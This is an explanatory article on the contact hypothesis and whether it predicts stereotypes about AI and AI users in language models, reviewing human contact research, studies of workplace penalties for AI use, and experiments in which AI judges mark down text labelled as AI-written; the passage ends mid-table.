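# The contact hypothesis and AI-related stereotypes in language models

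## The contact hypothesis and what it predicts about language models

The contact hypothesis is the claim in social psychology that meeting members of another group under suitable conditions reduces prejudice against that group. The American psychologist Gordon Allport gave it its best-known form in his 1954 book *The Nature of Prejudice*, when the United States had recently desegregated its armed forces and Americans were arguing over whether to desegregate schools. Researchers have since tested it in hundreds of studies of many groups, including Hindus and Muslims in an Indian factory and teenagers with intellectual disabilities working as school custodians in Philadelphia.

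Language models learn from text that people wrote, and they can reproduce the stereotypes in it. Many of those stereotypes concern long-familiar groups, such as women, immigrants or old people. Newer ones concern AI, such as the beliefs that AI systems are deceitful or that people who use them at work are lazy. Contact might help predict which of these stereotypes persist in models, since the people who write the text have met some groups and not others. That depends on how strongly contact affects people, and on what could count as contact for a program that doesn't meet people.

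### Allport's four conditions

Before Allport, American writers disagreed about whether mixing as equals would lead Black and white people to fear and open conflict or to mutual understanding. The first field studies gave some support to those who expected understanding. In the 1940s the sociologist Brophy surveyed white sailors in the newly desegregated Merchant Marine. According to Müller, Ninković and colleagues' textbook chapter *Intergroup Contact Theory*, sailors who had never served with a Black crewmate scored highest on prejudice, and those who had made four or more voyages with one scored lowest. Deutsch and Collins (1951) compared two public housing projects in Newark, where Black and white tenants lived in separate buildings, with two in New York, where flats were assigned without regard to race. White women in the New York projects thought more highly of their Black neighbours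 than those in Newark did.

Allport drew on this work, but he did not expect every meeting to help. He held that contact reduces prejudice when the situation has four features:

- equal status, so that neither group ranks above the other in the situation itself, whatever their standing outside it
- common goals, meaning a result that both groups want
- cooperation, so that they have to work together to reach that result
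- the support of authorities, law or custom

The political scientist Salma Mousa built all four conditions into an amateur football league in a Christian town in northern Iraq that the Islamic State had overrun a few years earlier. She added Muslim players to a randomly chosen half of the Christian teams. Teammates wore the same shirt, wanted to win the same matches and had to pass to one another, and church officials endorsed the league. For the Christian players, other Christians were the in-group, meaning the group they belonged to, and Muslims were an out-group.

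Allport's claim is about prejudice, a negative feeling or evaluation directed at a group. A stereotype is a belief that members of a group share some trait, whether or not they do. The two often occur together, but one can change without the other. For example, a man may grow fond of his elderly neighbours and still believe that old people cannot use computers. Most questions about bias in language models are about stereotypes, so evidence on prejudice alone does not answer them.

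### How large the effect is in people

*A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) pooled 515 studies, with 713 samples and about 250,000 people from 38 countries. In 94% of the samples, people with more contact tended to show less prejudice. The average correlation between contact and prejudice was about r = −0.21, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse relationship.

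Squaring the correlation gives 0.044, so differences in contact are associated with about 4% of the variation in prejudice between people. If we split a population in half by contact and again by prejudice, and both measures follow a bell curve, about 57 of every 100 people in the low-contact half fall in the more prejudiced half, compared with about 43 of every 100 in the high-contact half. The difference is real across a population, but contact is a poor predictor of any one person's prejudice. In the units that experimenters use, the correlation is equivalent to a difference of about 0.43 of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread).

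Some of that difference may not be caused by contact. Prejudiced people avoid the groups they dislike and tolerant people seek them out, so a survey would find less prejudice among people with more contact even if contact did not reduce prejudice. Surveys and field research made up 71% of the studies in the pool, and true experiments only 5%. Pettigrew (1998), in *Intergroup Contact Theory*, had already identified this selection bias as a problem for the field, but maintained that the benefits of friendship across groups outweigh it.

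Pettigrew and Tropp tested for selection bias by grouping the samples by how much choice people had about the contact. If selection produced the correlation, it should be weaker where people had no choice. It was stronger there, at −0.28, compared with −0.22 where they had full choice. The no-choice studies were also better designed on the whole, and once the analysis controlled for study quality, choice made no difference. This counts against selection as the whole explanation, although later work has reopened the question. *Understanding and harnessing intergroup contact in educational contexts* (McKeown, Vezzali and Stathi, 2025) reviews longitudinal studies in which people with more contact were less prejudiced than other people, but a rise in one person's contact did not reduce that person's prejudice.

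Random assignment removes the selection problem, because chance decides who has the contact. Paluck, Green and Green (2019) searched for studies that assigned contact at random and measured the outcome at least a day after the contact began. Out of hundreds of contact studies, they found 27. Of these, 24 found effects in the direction of less prejudice, and the average effect across the 27 was 0.39 of a standard deviation. But larger studies tended to report smaller effects, which suggests that small studies with disappointing results were not published. No study tested interracial contact on people older than 25.

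Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, addressed the bias from unpublished studies by starting from public registries, where researchers post their plans before they run an experiment. Lowe found 53 eligible experiments and obtained results for 41 of them, with 39,623 participants. In comparisons that isolated the effect of contact, the average effect was 0.08 of a standard deviation, which would move a yes-or-no outcome from 50% to 54%. Lowe expects about three in four future programmes to have an effect in the right direction.

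Many of these experiments involved little contact, and a defender of the hypothesis could argue that this explains their results. The median experiment provided an hour of contact, and half of them introduced each participant to only one member of the other group. But the longer programmes did no better. Two experiments randomised seating in Hungarian schools, which gave pupils several hundred hours of contact across ethnic lines or between boys and girls, and neither detected an effect.

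The evidence for Allport's conditions is also mixed. Pettigrew and Tropp found that contact had larger effects in programmes that tried to create the conditions but still had clear effects without them, so they concluded that the conditions help but aren't essential. Among the face-to-face experiments in Lowe's collection, the 14 that met all four conditions had slightly smaller effects than the rest. Experiments that randomly vary one condition give Allport more support. In Mexico, Greene and colleagues paired supporters of rival parties on a short task and told some pairs that both partners' answers would count equally towards the reward. The gain in tolerance lasted only in those pairs.

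Stereotypes are beliefs about a whole group, and contact has done least to change such beliefs. The difficulty is generalisation from the people met to the group they belong to. When the same experiment measured both, the effect on attitudes and behaviour towards the group as a whole was 0.14 to 0.20 of a standard deviation smaller than the effect on outcomes that included the people met. Mousa's footballers are the clearest case. Six months after the league ended, Christians from the mixed teams were 49 percentage points more likely than the others to train with Muslims, but no more likely to attend a mixed social event or eat at a restaurant in Mosul, a mostly Muslim city nearby.

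### Feelings, beliefs and the routes between them

Tropp and Pettigrew (2005), in *Differential Relationships Between Intergroup Contact and Affective and Cognitive Dimensions of Prejudice*, found that contact between groups is more strongly related to warmer feelings than to weaker stereotypes. They divided the measures in their large collection of studies into emotional ones, such as liking, and cognitive ones, such as agreement with stereotypes. They found the same pattern in a separate survey of people's feelings and beliefs. A person with many friends in another group may therefore like its members much more than someone without such friends does, but describe them in much the same terms.

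One exception is an experiment in the Norwegian army. Recruits who shared a room with members of ethnic minorities developed a more positive stereotype of immigrants' work ethic, but their opinion on whether immigrants make Norway a better place to live did not change. Living together for eight weeks may have given them unusually good evidence about how hard their roommates worked.

Allport and his contemporaries thought that contact reduces prejudice by teaching people about the other group. Pettigrew and Tropp (2008), in *How does intergroup contact reduce prejudice?*, compared this explanation with two others: that contact makes people less anxious about dealing with the group, and that it helps them feel and see things as its members do. Each explanation involves a possible mediator, a step through which a cause has its effect. To estimate a mediator's share of the effect, researchers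 measure how strongly contact is associated with the mediator, and how strongly the mediator is associated with prejudice among people with equal contact. They then multiply the two figures and divide the product by the total association between contact and prejudice.

| Mediator | Samples | Contact and mediator | Mediator and prejudice, at equal contact | Share of the total relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
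| Knowledge of the group | 17 | +0.22 | −0.08 | about 6% |
| Anxiety about meeting it | 60 | −0.29 | +0.31 | about 31% |
| Empathy and perspective taking | 14 | +0.35 | −0.32 | about 30% |

People with more contact knew more about the other group, but their knowledge was only weakly related to their prejudice. The shares overlap and come from different sets of samples, so they cannot be added together, and the correlations behind them cannot prove cause. Even so, knowledge accounts for so much less than the other two factors that the difference matters here. In training, a language model acquires something like knowledge, in the form of statistical associations between words. Nothing in that process obviously corresponds to a person relaxing in someone's company. If the human pattern carried over to models, knowledge would be the route open to them, and it would do little to reduce their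 prejudice.

However, information about a group might affect a model more than it affects a person. A person who dislikes a group can hear a fact in its favour and dismiss it. Pretraining has no such filter, and every sentence in the text slightly shifts the model's associations.

### Negative and indirect contact

Many encounters between groups go badly, but early researchers paid them little attention. Barlow and six co-authors (2012) found that bad contact predicted increased prejudice more strongly than good contact predicted reduced prejudice. Later findings are mixed. *The contact hypothesis and the virtual revolution* (Bond, Dixon and colleagues, 2023) cites a review in which some studies found no difference and others found that good contact was the stronger predictor. Researchers agree more widely that good contact is more common.

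Bond and colleagues surveyed Black and white residents of the United Kingdom, and Catholics and Protestants in Northern Ireland. Good face-to-face contact was the most frequent kind and the most strongly related to prejudice. Bad contact, however, was generally more strongly related to prejudice when it happened online than in person. The surveys did not set out to study language models, but models learn from the written record, which probably holds a larger share of bad contact than life does. A friendly chat at a bus stop leaves no text, while a quarrel on a forum stays online for years, where onlookers and the software that collects training text can find it.

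Indirect contact is contact without a meeting. It has three main forms:

- Extended contact is knowing that someone in one's own group has a friend in the other. Bond and colleagues quote an assessment that its effects are usually weaker than those of direct contact when one analysis includes both.
- Media-based contact is seeing or reading about the other group. In an experiment that McKeown and colleagues describe, primary-school children who watched videos of friendships between groups had better attitudes afterwards than children who did not.
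- Imagined contact is picturing a meeting in one's mind. McKeown and colleagues report that school programmes have used it with success.

These findings make it less strange to speak of contact through text, since reading a story about a friendship can change a person's attitude. Lowe also found, unexpectedly, that the seven online experiments in the collection had effects about 0.25 of a standard deviation larger than the face-to-face ones. In six of the seven, participants exchanged only typed messages. People may feel less anxious when typing, and they may also guess more easily what the experimenter hopes to find. Six of the seven experiments concerned political opponents, so the result may not extend to other groups.

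Contact also seems to have less effect on people who already have a great deal of it. Earlier research had found that the correlation between contact and prejudice is weaker for members of minorities (−0.18) than for members of majorities (−0.23). In *The Wallpaper Effect*, Barlow, Hornsey and colleagues (2013) followed this up by studying 925 Māori and 3,805 New Zealanders of European descent. Among Māori in largely Māori neighbourhoods, those who spent more time with European friends felt warmer towards Europeans. In mostly European neighbourhoods, this relation was weak or absent. The researchers suggest that one more meeting changes little when the other group is already everywhere, like wallpaper.

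### How a language model acquires a stereotype

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first and largest, pretraining, the model learns to predict text. It receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. Repeating this over trillions of words teaches the model grammar, facts and stereotypes.

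The arithmetic shows why. Suppose that in the training text a share *q* of the sentences that begin "He used a chatbot for the report because he was" go on with "lazy", and the rest go on with something else. The standard penalty for the model is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. If it gives "lazy" the probability *p*, its average penalty is

−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

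which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. If 30% of such sentences end in "lazy", the best the model can do is to predict "lazy" 30% of the time. The figure describes sentences and says nothing about how many chatbot users are lazy. Writers seldom mention what strikes them as ordinary, so a conscientious colleague who used a chatbot for a report may never appear in the text at all. A sentence from someone who has worked beside such colleagues for years counts for as much as a sentence from someone who has never met one, and a much-copied article counts many times over unless the developer removes the copies.

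In post-training, which follows pretraining, the developer first trains the model to imitate examples of good answers, then trains it towards answers that people or other models rate highly. If raters mark down answers that call old people bad with computers, the model learns to answer questions about old people and computers more carefully. But it may keep the associations it learned in pretraining. The same model might still write a story in which the grandfather cannot open his email, or rate a job application lower when it shows that the applicant is old. Asking a model for its opinion of a group can therefore give different results from having it choose between people.

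### What could count as contact for a model

Pettigrew and Tropp counted only face-to-face interaction between members of distinct groups as contact, and left out studies in which people only received information about a group. By that standard, no language model has had contact with anyone, so the hypothesis applies to language models only by analogy. The analogy can take at least three forms, which lead to different predictions.

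The version of the hypothesis closest to Allport's concerns writers' contact, meaning whether the people who wrote the training text had met the group they describe. Contact changes how people write about a group, and the model learns from their writing. If the text mentions two groups equally often, this version predicts that the model's stereotypes will be weaker for the group that more of the writers have met. AI systems are a clear case of low contact, because most people who wrote about thinking machines before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 had never had a real conversation with one.

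This effect is likely to be small, and a short calculation shows how small. Let *c* be the share of passages about a group whose writers have met it. Let *s*₁ be the share of those passages that carry the stereotype, and *s*₀ the share among passages by everyone else. The model learns from the mixture, in which the stereotype appears at the rate

*c* × *s*₁ + (1 − *c*) × *s*₀

If the rate of the stereotype were 30% among writers without contact and 26% among writers with it, a gap of four points, as in Lowe's estimate for people, then raising the share of writers with contact from 10% to 90% would lower the overall rate only from 29.6% to 26.4%. Contact also changes feelings more than beliefs, so it should affect the warmth of the writing more than the traits ascribed to the group. Selection is a problem here too, because people who like a group both meet it more and write about it more kindly.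 A link between contact and kinder text would therefore not prove that contact was the cause.

In-group text is text that members of a group wrote themselves, as opposed to text others wrote about them. If training on in-group text stands in for meeting the group, the contact hypothesis predicts that it will weaken a model's stereotypes about the group more than training on the same amount of outsiders' text on the same subjects. The subjects must match because people mostly write about things other than their own group. A nurse's posts about gardening contain no statements about nurses, but they may still weaken the model's association between the word "nurse" and a few stock traits if the text shows who wrote them. For AI systems, in-group text is text they produced, and the web now contains a good deal of it.

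The remaining form of contact happens while the model is in use. A model interacts with people and other programs, and it may also read that someone has had good or bad dealings with a group, which is described contact. Neither normally changes the model's weights, so the effect lasts only while the exchange stays in the text the model is working from, unless the developer later trains on it. The contact hypothesis predicts that a model will give less stereotyped answers about a group after a record or description of good dealings with it, and more stereotyped answers after bad ones. If Barlow's asymmetry carried over, the bad dealings would have the larger effect. A fair test needs a comparison with equally cheerful text about something else, since a friendly passage may make all of a model's later answers friendlier.

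Researchers have tried versions of the contact hypothesis in prompts that describe contact, and in simulated hiring, where a model sees the results of its own choices. People in Allport's housing projects met their neighbours whether or not they chose to, but an employer who stops hiring members of a group after one poor result learns nothing more about them, so early bad luck can harden into a belief.

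### Rival predictors

A pattern that fits the contact hypothesis may have a simpler cause, and three candidates need no contact at all.

One possible influence on a model's stereotypes is how often a group appears in the training text. When a group is rarely mentioned, a few documents determine most of what the model associates with it, so a single hostile or silly one can have a large effect. That effect shrinks as mentions increase. On this view, stereotypes should be crudest for the groups people seldom write about. Writers often have more contact with the groups they mention more, but there are exceptions. They often mention astronauts but almost never meet one, while they regularly see office cleaners but hardly ever write about them. If frequency matters more than writers' contact, models should have a more varied picture of astronauts than of cleaners. If contact matters more, the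 reverse should be true.

Salience is how prominent a group is in public discussion, regardless of how much real contact people have with it. Unlike a plain count of mentions, it concerns passages in which membership of the group is the point. A news report about immigrants repeatedly puts the label next to a claim, while a report about a plumber who happens to be an immigrant may never use the word. Greater salience produces more labelled mentions, and the tone of the coverage determines what the model learns from them. In the earlier calculation, a near-complete change in who had met the group moved the stereotype rate by about three percentage points. If a wave of hostile coverage doubled the number of passages about the group, and 60% of the new ones carried the stereotype, the rate would rise from 30% to 45%. The stereotypes in models trained on successive years of text should therefore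 change with news coverage, even when the amount of contact with the group stays the same.

The last candidate is whether post-training targeted the stereotype. Developers have worked for years on bias by sex, race and religion because of laws, press coverage and ready-made tests. They have given much less attention to stereotypes about people who use chatbots. If targeting is what matters, stereotypes that nobody trained against will persist, and those that developers did target will fade from direct answers sooner than from stories, rankings and hiring choices. Writers' contact gives no reason to expect that split, because it affects the pretraining text, before developers train the model to prefer some answers over others.

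People who use AI at work are an unusually good test case because the predictors conflict. Contact with them has grown very fast, and many people who now write about AI use it themselves. Discussion of them has also grown, much of it hostile, and experiments on how people judge such colleagues find some suspicion too. Writers' contact predicts that the stereotype of the lazy AI user should be weaker in models trained on recent text than in models trained on text from a few years ago, while salience with a hostile tone predicts that it should be stronger.

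## How people judge colleagues who use AI

Researchers have studied the reputation of AI users mostly by describing a worker to evaluators and varying whether the worker had used AI. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) reported the best-known series, four preregistered experiments with 4,439 participants, in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*. They found that people who use AI at work expect others to think less of them, and that others do. Evaluators who often used AI themselves were an exception. This looks like the pattern the contact hypothesis predicts, although using AI is different from having contact with people who use it.

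### The four experiments

*People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes four experiments. In the first, 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard tool. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to see them as lazier, easier to replace, less competent and less diligent. They were also less willing to tell anyone which tool they had used.

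The second experiment tested whether such fears were justified. In it, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had received help from AI, help from another source such as a coworker, or no help. Participants rated the employees who had help from AI as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than either of the other groups.

In *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024) expected lower ratings for AI help because of attribution theory, which concerns how people infer the causes of what others do. They explain that AI reduces the effort and ability a result requires, so a good result becomes weaker evidence of either. But help from a coworker should weaken the evidence in the same way. The lower ratings for AI help suggest that readers assumed AI had done more of the work than a coworker would, or that they already held a stereotype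 about people who use it.

In the third experiment, 801 people did a visual task and reported how often they used AI. Another 1,718 people then acted as hiring managers and chose between candidates who used AI every day and candidates who never did. The managers knew that their own pay depended on how well the chosen candidate had performed. Managers who did not use AI tended to pick candidates who did not use it either, and the more often managers used AI, the more likely they were to pick a daily user.

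In the fourth experiment, 1,006 people judged candidates for a manual task, such as writing notes by hand, or a digital one, such as sending personalised emails. Some candidates regularly used AI and others used traditional tools such as Microsoft Office. Evaluators who did not use AI were more likely to think the AI users were lazy, and evaluators who thought a candidate was lazy also thought the candidate was a worse fit for the job. Neowin's *Using generative AI at work makes co-workers question your competence, study claims* adds that, apart from perceived laziness, AI use lowered perceived fit for manual tasks and raised it for digital ones, which partly offset the laziness judgement. Dolan writes that the penalty on digital tasks disappeared and AI users came out slightly ahead.

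An evaluator could think a candidate who uses AI is lazy and still consider them suitable, because the tool is useful for the job. The lack of a hiring penalty therefore doesn't show that the stereotype has gone.

### Using a tool and meeting its users

Fuqua School of Business' *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, a summary from the researchers' own university, reports that the bias disappears when evaluators are frequent AI users. This finding does not test the contact hypothesis, because Allport's claim was about outsiders, and a manager who uses AI every day belongs to the group being judged. A test would compare non-users who work alongside many AI users with non-users who work alongside few, which Reif and her colleagues did not do. They also asked people how much they already used AI instead of assigning anyone to use it, which leaves at least three other explanations for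 the result.

The first is self-selection, which also complicates surveys of contact between groups. People who think using AI is lazy have a reason not to start. An experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) offers indirect support. Workers relied less on AI when an HR manager could see how much they used it, and the evidence suggested they were projecting their own standards onto the manager. When evaluators rated 20 profiles with different levels of accuracy and AI use, a profile that was 10 percentage points less accurate could rank higher if the worker had relied less on AI. If people who judge AI users harshly expect to be judged the same way, many of them will avoid AI.

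In-group favouritism would also produce the pattern. The hiring experiment gives this explanation some support, because frequent users preferred AI users rather than just not penalising them. The contact hypothesis predicts less prejudice, but not a preference. However, the managers had money at stake, and some may have preferred AI users because they expected them to perform better.

Lastly, people who use AI know more about what it does. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* (Wu and Jiao, 2026) lists work that onlookers don't see, such as designing prompts, sifting information, and checking and correcting output. Someone who has spent an afternoon correcting a chatbot's report is less likely to assume that a colleague's AI-assisted report took no effort. Knowledge explained little of the effect of contact in Pettigrew and Tropp's analysis, but it may matter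 more here, since calling someone lazy is partly a factual claim about how much work they did.

An experiment at a large Chinese technology company helps to separate these explanations. In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) had 1,026 engineers assess a piece of Python code labelled as written by another engineer, with or without AI. The code was always the same, so any difference was attribution bias, a change in judgement caused only by what people are told about who or what made the work. According to *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025), the AI label lowered the author's average competence rating from 6.80 to 6.18 on an 11-point scale, a drop of 9%, but did not significantly change the rating of the code.

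The penalty came entirely from engineers who had not adopted the company's AI assistant. It was 0.46 of a standard deviation among these engineers and a negligible 0.02 among adopters. Adopters did not rate AI users more highly, which counts against simple favouritism. Contact with AI users does not explain the result well either. The company had installed the assistant on every work device and promoted it, and 41% of its engineers had used it at least once within a year. Unless adoption was concentrated in particular teams, most non-adopters must have had colleagues who used the assistant, yet they still marked AI users down. Self-selection and knowledge of the tool both fit the result better, but the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

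### When evaluator and worker know each other

Most of these evaluators judged strangers. Reif told Dolan that the penalty might be weaker if the evaluator already knows the worker, for example when someone with a long-standing reputation for hard work starts using AI.

*The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025) came close to testing this. Its 11 studies, with 3,846 participants, found that people pay workers less for work done with AI. In the first, participants offered a graphic designer $47 on average for an advertisement, but $33 if the designer would use AI. In another, with 200 participants, half imagined that they had worked with the designer for four years, and the other half imagined that they had just found one.

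| Imagined history | Payment without AI | Payment with AI | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $48 | $36 | $12 |
| Four years | $53 | $40 | $13 |

A shared history with the designer raised the payment but did not shrink the reduction for using AI. This is weak evidence against the contact hypothesis, because the history was imaginary and participants had no reason to think that the designer had used AI during those four years. The reduction also may not involve a stereotype. Kim and colleagues traced it to a belief that workers who use AI deserve less credit, and a customer can pay less for an easier job without thinking the designer is lazy.

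Wu and Jiao analysed 375 responses, collected in two waves, from people who actually worked together. Coworkers who perceived more AI use by a colleague reported helping that colleague less, and they were more likely to attribute the AI use to laziness or a wish to avoid responsibility. The suspicion of avoiding responsibility accounted for more of the link between perceived AI use and reduced help. Both suspicions were stronger when it was hard to separate the colleague's work from the AI's. Colleagues usually share goals and cooperate, which are two of Allport's conditions, so ordinary office contact evidently does not remove these suspicions. It may still reduce them, but the survey had no comparison group of strangers to test this. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because people who already dislike a colleague may be quicker to notice that colleague using AI.

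### Who bears the penalty and who attracts suspicion

Acar and colleagues state that the competence penalty was larger for women and older workers. But in their second experiment, Reif and colleagues found a similar penalty regardless of the employee's age, gender or occupation. They used 384 descriptions that varied these traits along with the source of help. Reif was surprised by the result, having thought that a 25-year-old and someone over 40 might fare differently.

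Çıtak and Reif and colleagues disagree less about gender than they appear to. Çıtak reports that the AI label lowered ratings of female engineers by 0.83 points and of male engineers by 0.41. If the groups were of similar size, the published statistics imply that the 0.42-point difference between those drops has a standard error of about 0.25. The difference therefore falls a little short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The largest drop, 1.79 points, occurred when men who had not adopted the assistant rated women who had used AI, but this figure comes from a small part of the sample. The penalty may well be larger for women in software engineering, where colleagues already question their competence, but not in the wider range of jobs that Reif and colleagues described.

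The code-review experiment varied the author's gender and use of AI, but not the author's age. The evidence about older workers, here engineers aged 32 or over, comes from the company's usage records and a separate survey of 919 engineers. Older engineers used the assistant less and expected a slightly larger penalty from their managers, 1.96 on a seven-point scale compared with 1.77 for younger engineers. This is the penalty they feared, so it does not conflict with Reif's finding about how observers judge.

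People may be suspected of using AI even if they don't disclose it or haven't used it. In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) examined who attracts this suspicion. They showed Americans the profiles of fictional freelancers, each with a press release as a writing sample. People had written all the releases, but the researchers edited half of them to sound more like AI, with wordier sentences and rarer words. Across three experiments, with 334, 334 and 272 usable participants, they varied the freelancer's apparent gender, race or nationality.

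| Freelancer's apparent identity | Share of ratings suspecting AI |
|---|---|
| Man / woman | 42.2% / 35.3% |
| White / Black | 40.2% / 37.2% |
| East Asian / white American | 42.0% / 35.1% |

The difference by race was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference by nationality once the analysis accounted for writing style. The gender difference remained, with men attracting more suspicion than women, mainly when the releases sounded like AI. Kadoma and colleagues had predicted this difference, reasoning that people associate white men with technology. Women may still lose more than men when people conclude that they used AI.

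Participants treated freelancers from every group worse when they suspected them of using AI. They rated their likelihood of hiring a freelancer at around 75 out of 100 when they were sure a human had written the text, and at about 40 when they were sure it was AI. Some may have disliked the writing first and suspected AI afterwards, so suspicion may not explain the whole gap. About 80% of the participants said they used generative AI tools themselves, so people who occasionally use AI can evidently still mark others down for it. Kadoma (2026) later revisited the study in *Beyond Fairness Metrics*, a dissertation on how AI tools can lead to unequal outcomes even when they make no decisions.

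### Does the penalty fade as AI use spreads?

If familiarity with AI removes the penalty, the penalty should shrink as more people use AI, but researchers have disagreed about whether it will. Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments on trust in people who disclose AI use. They found a smaller penalty among evaluators who liked technology, but it did not vanish, and they expected it to persist. In a supplementary study that Neowin reports, Reif and colleagues found that telling participants AI use was common in a workplace made no significant difference to their judgements.

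*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 447 Microsoft engineers, 97.8% of whom used AI to generate code at least occasionally. In October and November 2025, each engineer reviewed four pieces of code. A note with the code stated whether the author had used AI, and a title identified the author as a junior or a very senior engineer. Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or of the author's competence or laziness. The estimated competence penalty was 0.07 standard deviations, and the margin of error excluded a penalty as large as the 0.31 found overall among the Chinese company's engineers. Reviewers did rate identical code as better when its author was identified as senior.

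Some participants may have missed the sentence about AI use. The researchers did not check whether each participant had noticed it, while the author's title was in a header that stayed on the screen. Among reviews with written feedback, 28 of 238 mentioned AI when participants were told the author had used it, compared with 7 of 236 when they were told the author had not. This suggests that at least some participants read the sentence, but others' inattention could hide a small penalty for using AI.

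Even if the penalty really was absent at Microsoft, the result cannot show whether familiarity with AI or with people who use it removed the penalty, because nearly everyone there uses AI and works with others who do. Participants were also very comfortable with their managers knowing that they used AI, which resembles Allport's condition of support from authority. Such support is probably not enough by itself, because the Chinese company also promoted its assistant.

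In March and April 2026, the software company Atlassian had 961 American office workers evaluate the same email summarising a business proposal (*New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*). *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026), a review of the field, reports that Atlassian found employees were less willing to recommend a colleague for a project if the colleague disclosed using AI, even though the quality of the work was the same. Atlassian also found that this penalty depended on the organisation's culture.

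The task may explain part of the difference between Microsoft and Atlassian. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes experiments in which people thought less of someone who used AI for personal messages, even if the person finished the message and was open about using AI. They were far less critical of AI use for code or schedules. A business email is somewhere in between. The suitability of the task also mattered in the fourth experiment by Reif and colleagues. A penalty could therefore fade among programmers but persist for people who write to clients.

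*Inspired or entitled?*, a study of AI-assisted performance, argues that as AI becomes standard, colleagues learn less about a person from the fact that they use it, and respond more to what they produce. On that view, the penalty could disappear even if no one's opinion of AI users improved, because colleagues would no longer think of them as a group.

### Whose judgements get written down

A language model learns about AI users only from what people write, and the people who know most about using AI have reasons not to mention that they use it. Participants in Reif's first experiment were reluctant to disclose their AI use. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelancers, reviews research showing that many workers conceal their AI use, especially in high-stakes or personal tasks. These people still write a great deal, but readers cannot tell that an AI user wrote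 it.

*AI and the research assistant* (2026) found 1,167 disclosures of AI use among 16,300 economics working papers from after 2022, or about 7%. The other 93% include papers whose authors did not use AI and some whose authors used it but did not mention it. Stigma may not be the main reason for not disclosing. The paper's model of stigma implies that coauthors should disclose more readily than single authors, since readers cannot tell which coauthor used the tool, yet single authors disclosed more often. Most of the disclosures also came from only a few sources, so local documentation habits may explain much of the pattern.

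Such silence could slow the decline of hostile passages in training text as more people use AI. Suppose 10% of the passages that AI users write about AI users call them lazy, compared with 40% of those that other people write. If everyone writes about the subject equally often, a rise in the share of users from 20% to 60% of the population cuts the share of hostile passages from 34% to 22%. If users write about it only a quarter as often as non-users, the same rise cuts it from 38% to 32%. About half of the improvement is lost, although users' opinions are the same in both cases. The effect would be smaller or reversed if enthusiasts proud of using AI wrote more than everyone else.

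Research on this prejudice also adds to the written record of it. LeadDev's *Are you paying the AI competence penalty?* (2025) opens with the finding that developers who use AI are rated less competent, and articles by Dolan and Neowin describe employees whom others consider lazy for using it. These articles repeatedly put "AI" and "lazy" in the same sentence, even though they report the prejudice without endorsing it. An AI judge, a language model asked to rate or choose between pieces of work, may have been trained on many more articles about the penalty than accounts by people who used AI and worked hard.

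## How AI judges treat work labelled as made with AI

Schools, employers and scientific conferences have begun to use language models to grade essays, screen applications and review papers. Several experiments have tested whether these AI judges give work a lower mark when it is labelled as made by AI, and in most of them the judges did, as people do. Without a label, however, language models often prefer machine-written text, and in some tasks they choose it far more often than people do. These results are hard to reconcile with the contact hypothesis, because familiarity with machine-written text evidently does not make models favour work labelled as made by AI.

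### Labels on Queneau's style exercises

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells one trivial story ninety-nine times in different styles, including a sonnet, Cockney dialect and a version without the letter "e". For *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took 30 of these exercises in Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the plainest version of the story in the same 30 styles. They then asked 556 people and 13 language models which of the two versions better matched each style.

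The texts stayed the same throughout the experiment, and only the labels changed:

- With no labels, judges saw only "Version A" and "Version B".
- With true labels, one version carried the words "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and the other "AI-generated, written by GPT-4".
- With reversed labels, GPT-4's version carried Queneau's name, and Queneau's version carried GPT-4's.

The table gives the share of choices that went to GPT-4's version.

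| Judges | No labels | True labels | Reversed labels | Attribution bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

Attribution bias here is the share of judges who chose GPT-4's text when it was labelled "human", minus the share who chose it when it was labelled "AI". The bias is 34.3 percentage points for models (64.1 − 29.8) and 13.7 for people (61.5 − 47.8). The quality of the writing cancels out because both shares concern the same texts. The calculation cannot separate a penalty for the AI label from a bonus for the human one, because every labelled pair had one label of each kind.

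All 13 models favoured the text with the human label, and each did so more strongly than people did on average. Llama 4 Maverick had the smallest bias and GPT-3.5 Turbo the largest.

Haverals and Martin conclude that models amplify the human bias, but the human figure depends heavily on the task. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) ran the same kind of label swap with online workers, who compared rephrased Wikipedia introductions, news summaries and persuasive paragraphs. The same subtraction gives an attribution bias of about 33 points for rephrasing, 37 for summaries and 32 for persuasion. These workers responded to the labels about as strongly as the models did in the Queneau task. Models were more biased than people in judging Queneau's exercises, but they may not be for other kinds of writing.

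### Neutral labels and other writers

The original labels contrasted Queneau, a celebrated author, with a piece of software, so a judge might have been responding to his reputation. Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the experiment on models, using differently worded labels.

| Labels | AI text labelled AI | AI text labelled human | Attribution bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with names | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
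| "written by an award-winning AI" / "written by a human" | 41.0% | 60.6% | 19.6 points |
| "AI-authored" / "Human-authored" | 39.6% | 62.7% | 23.1 points |

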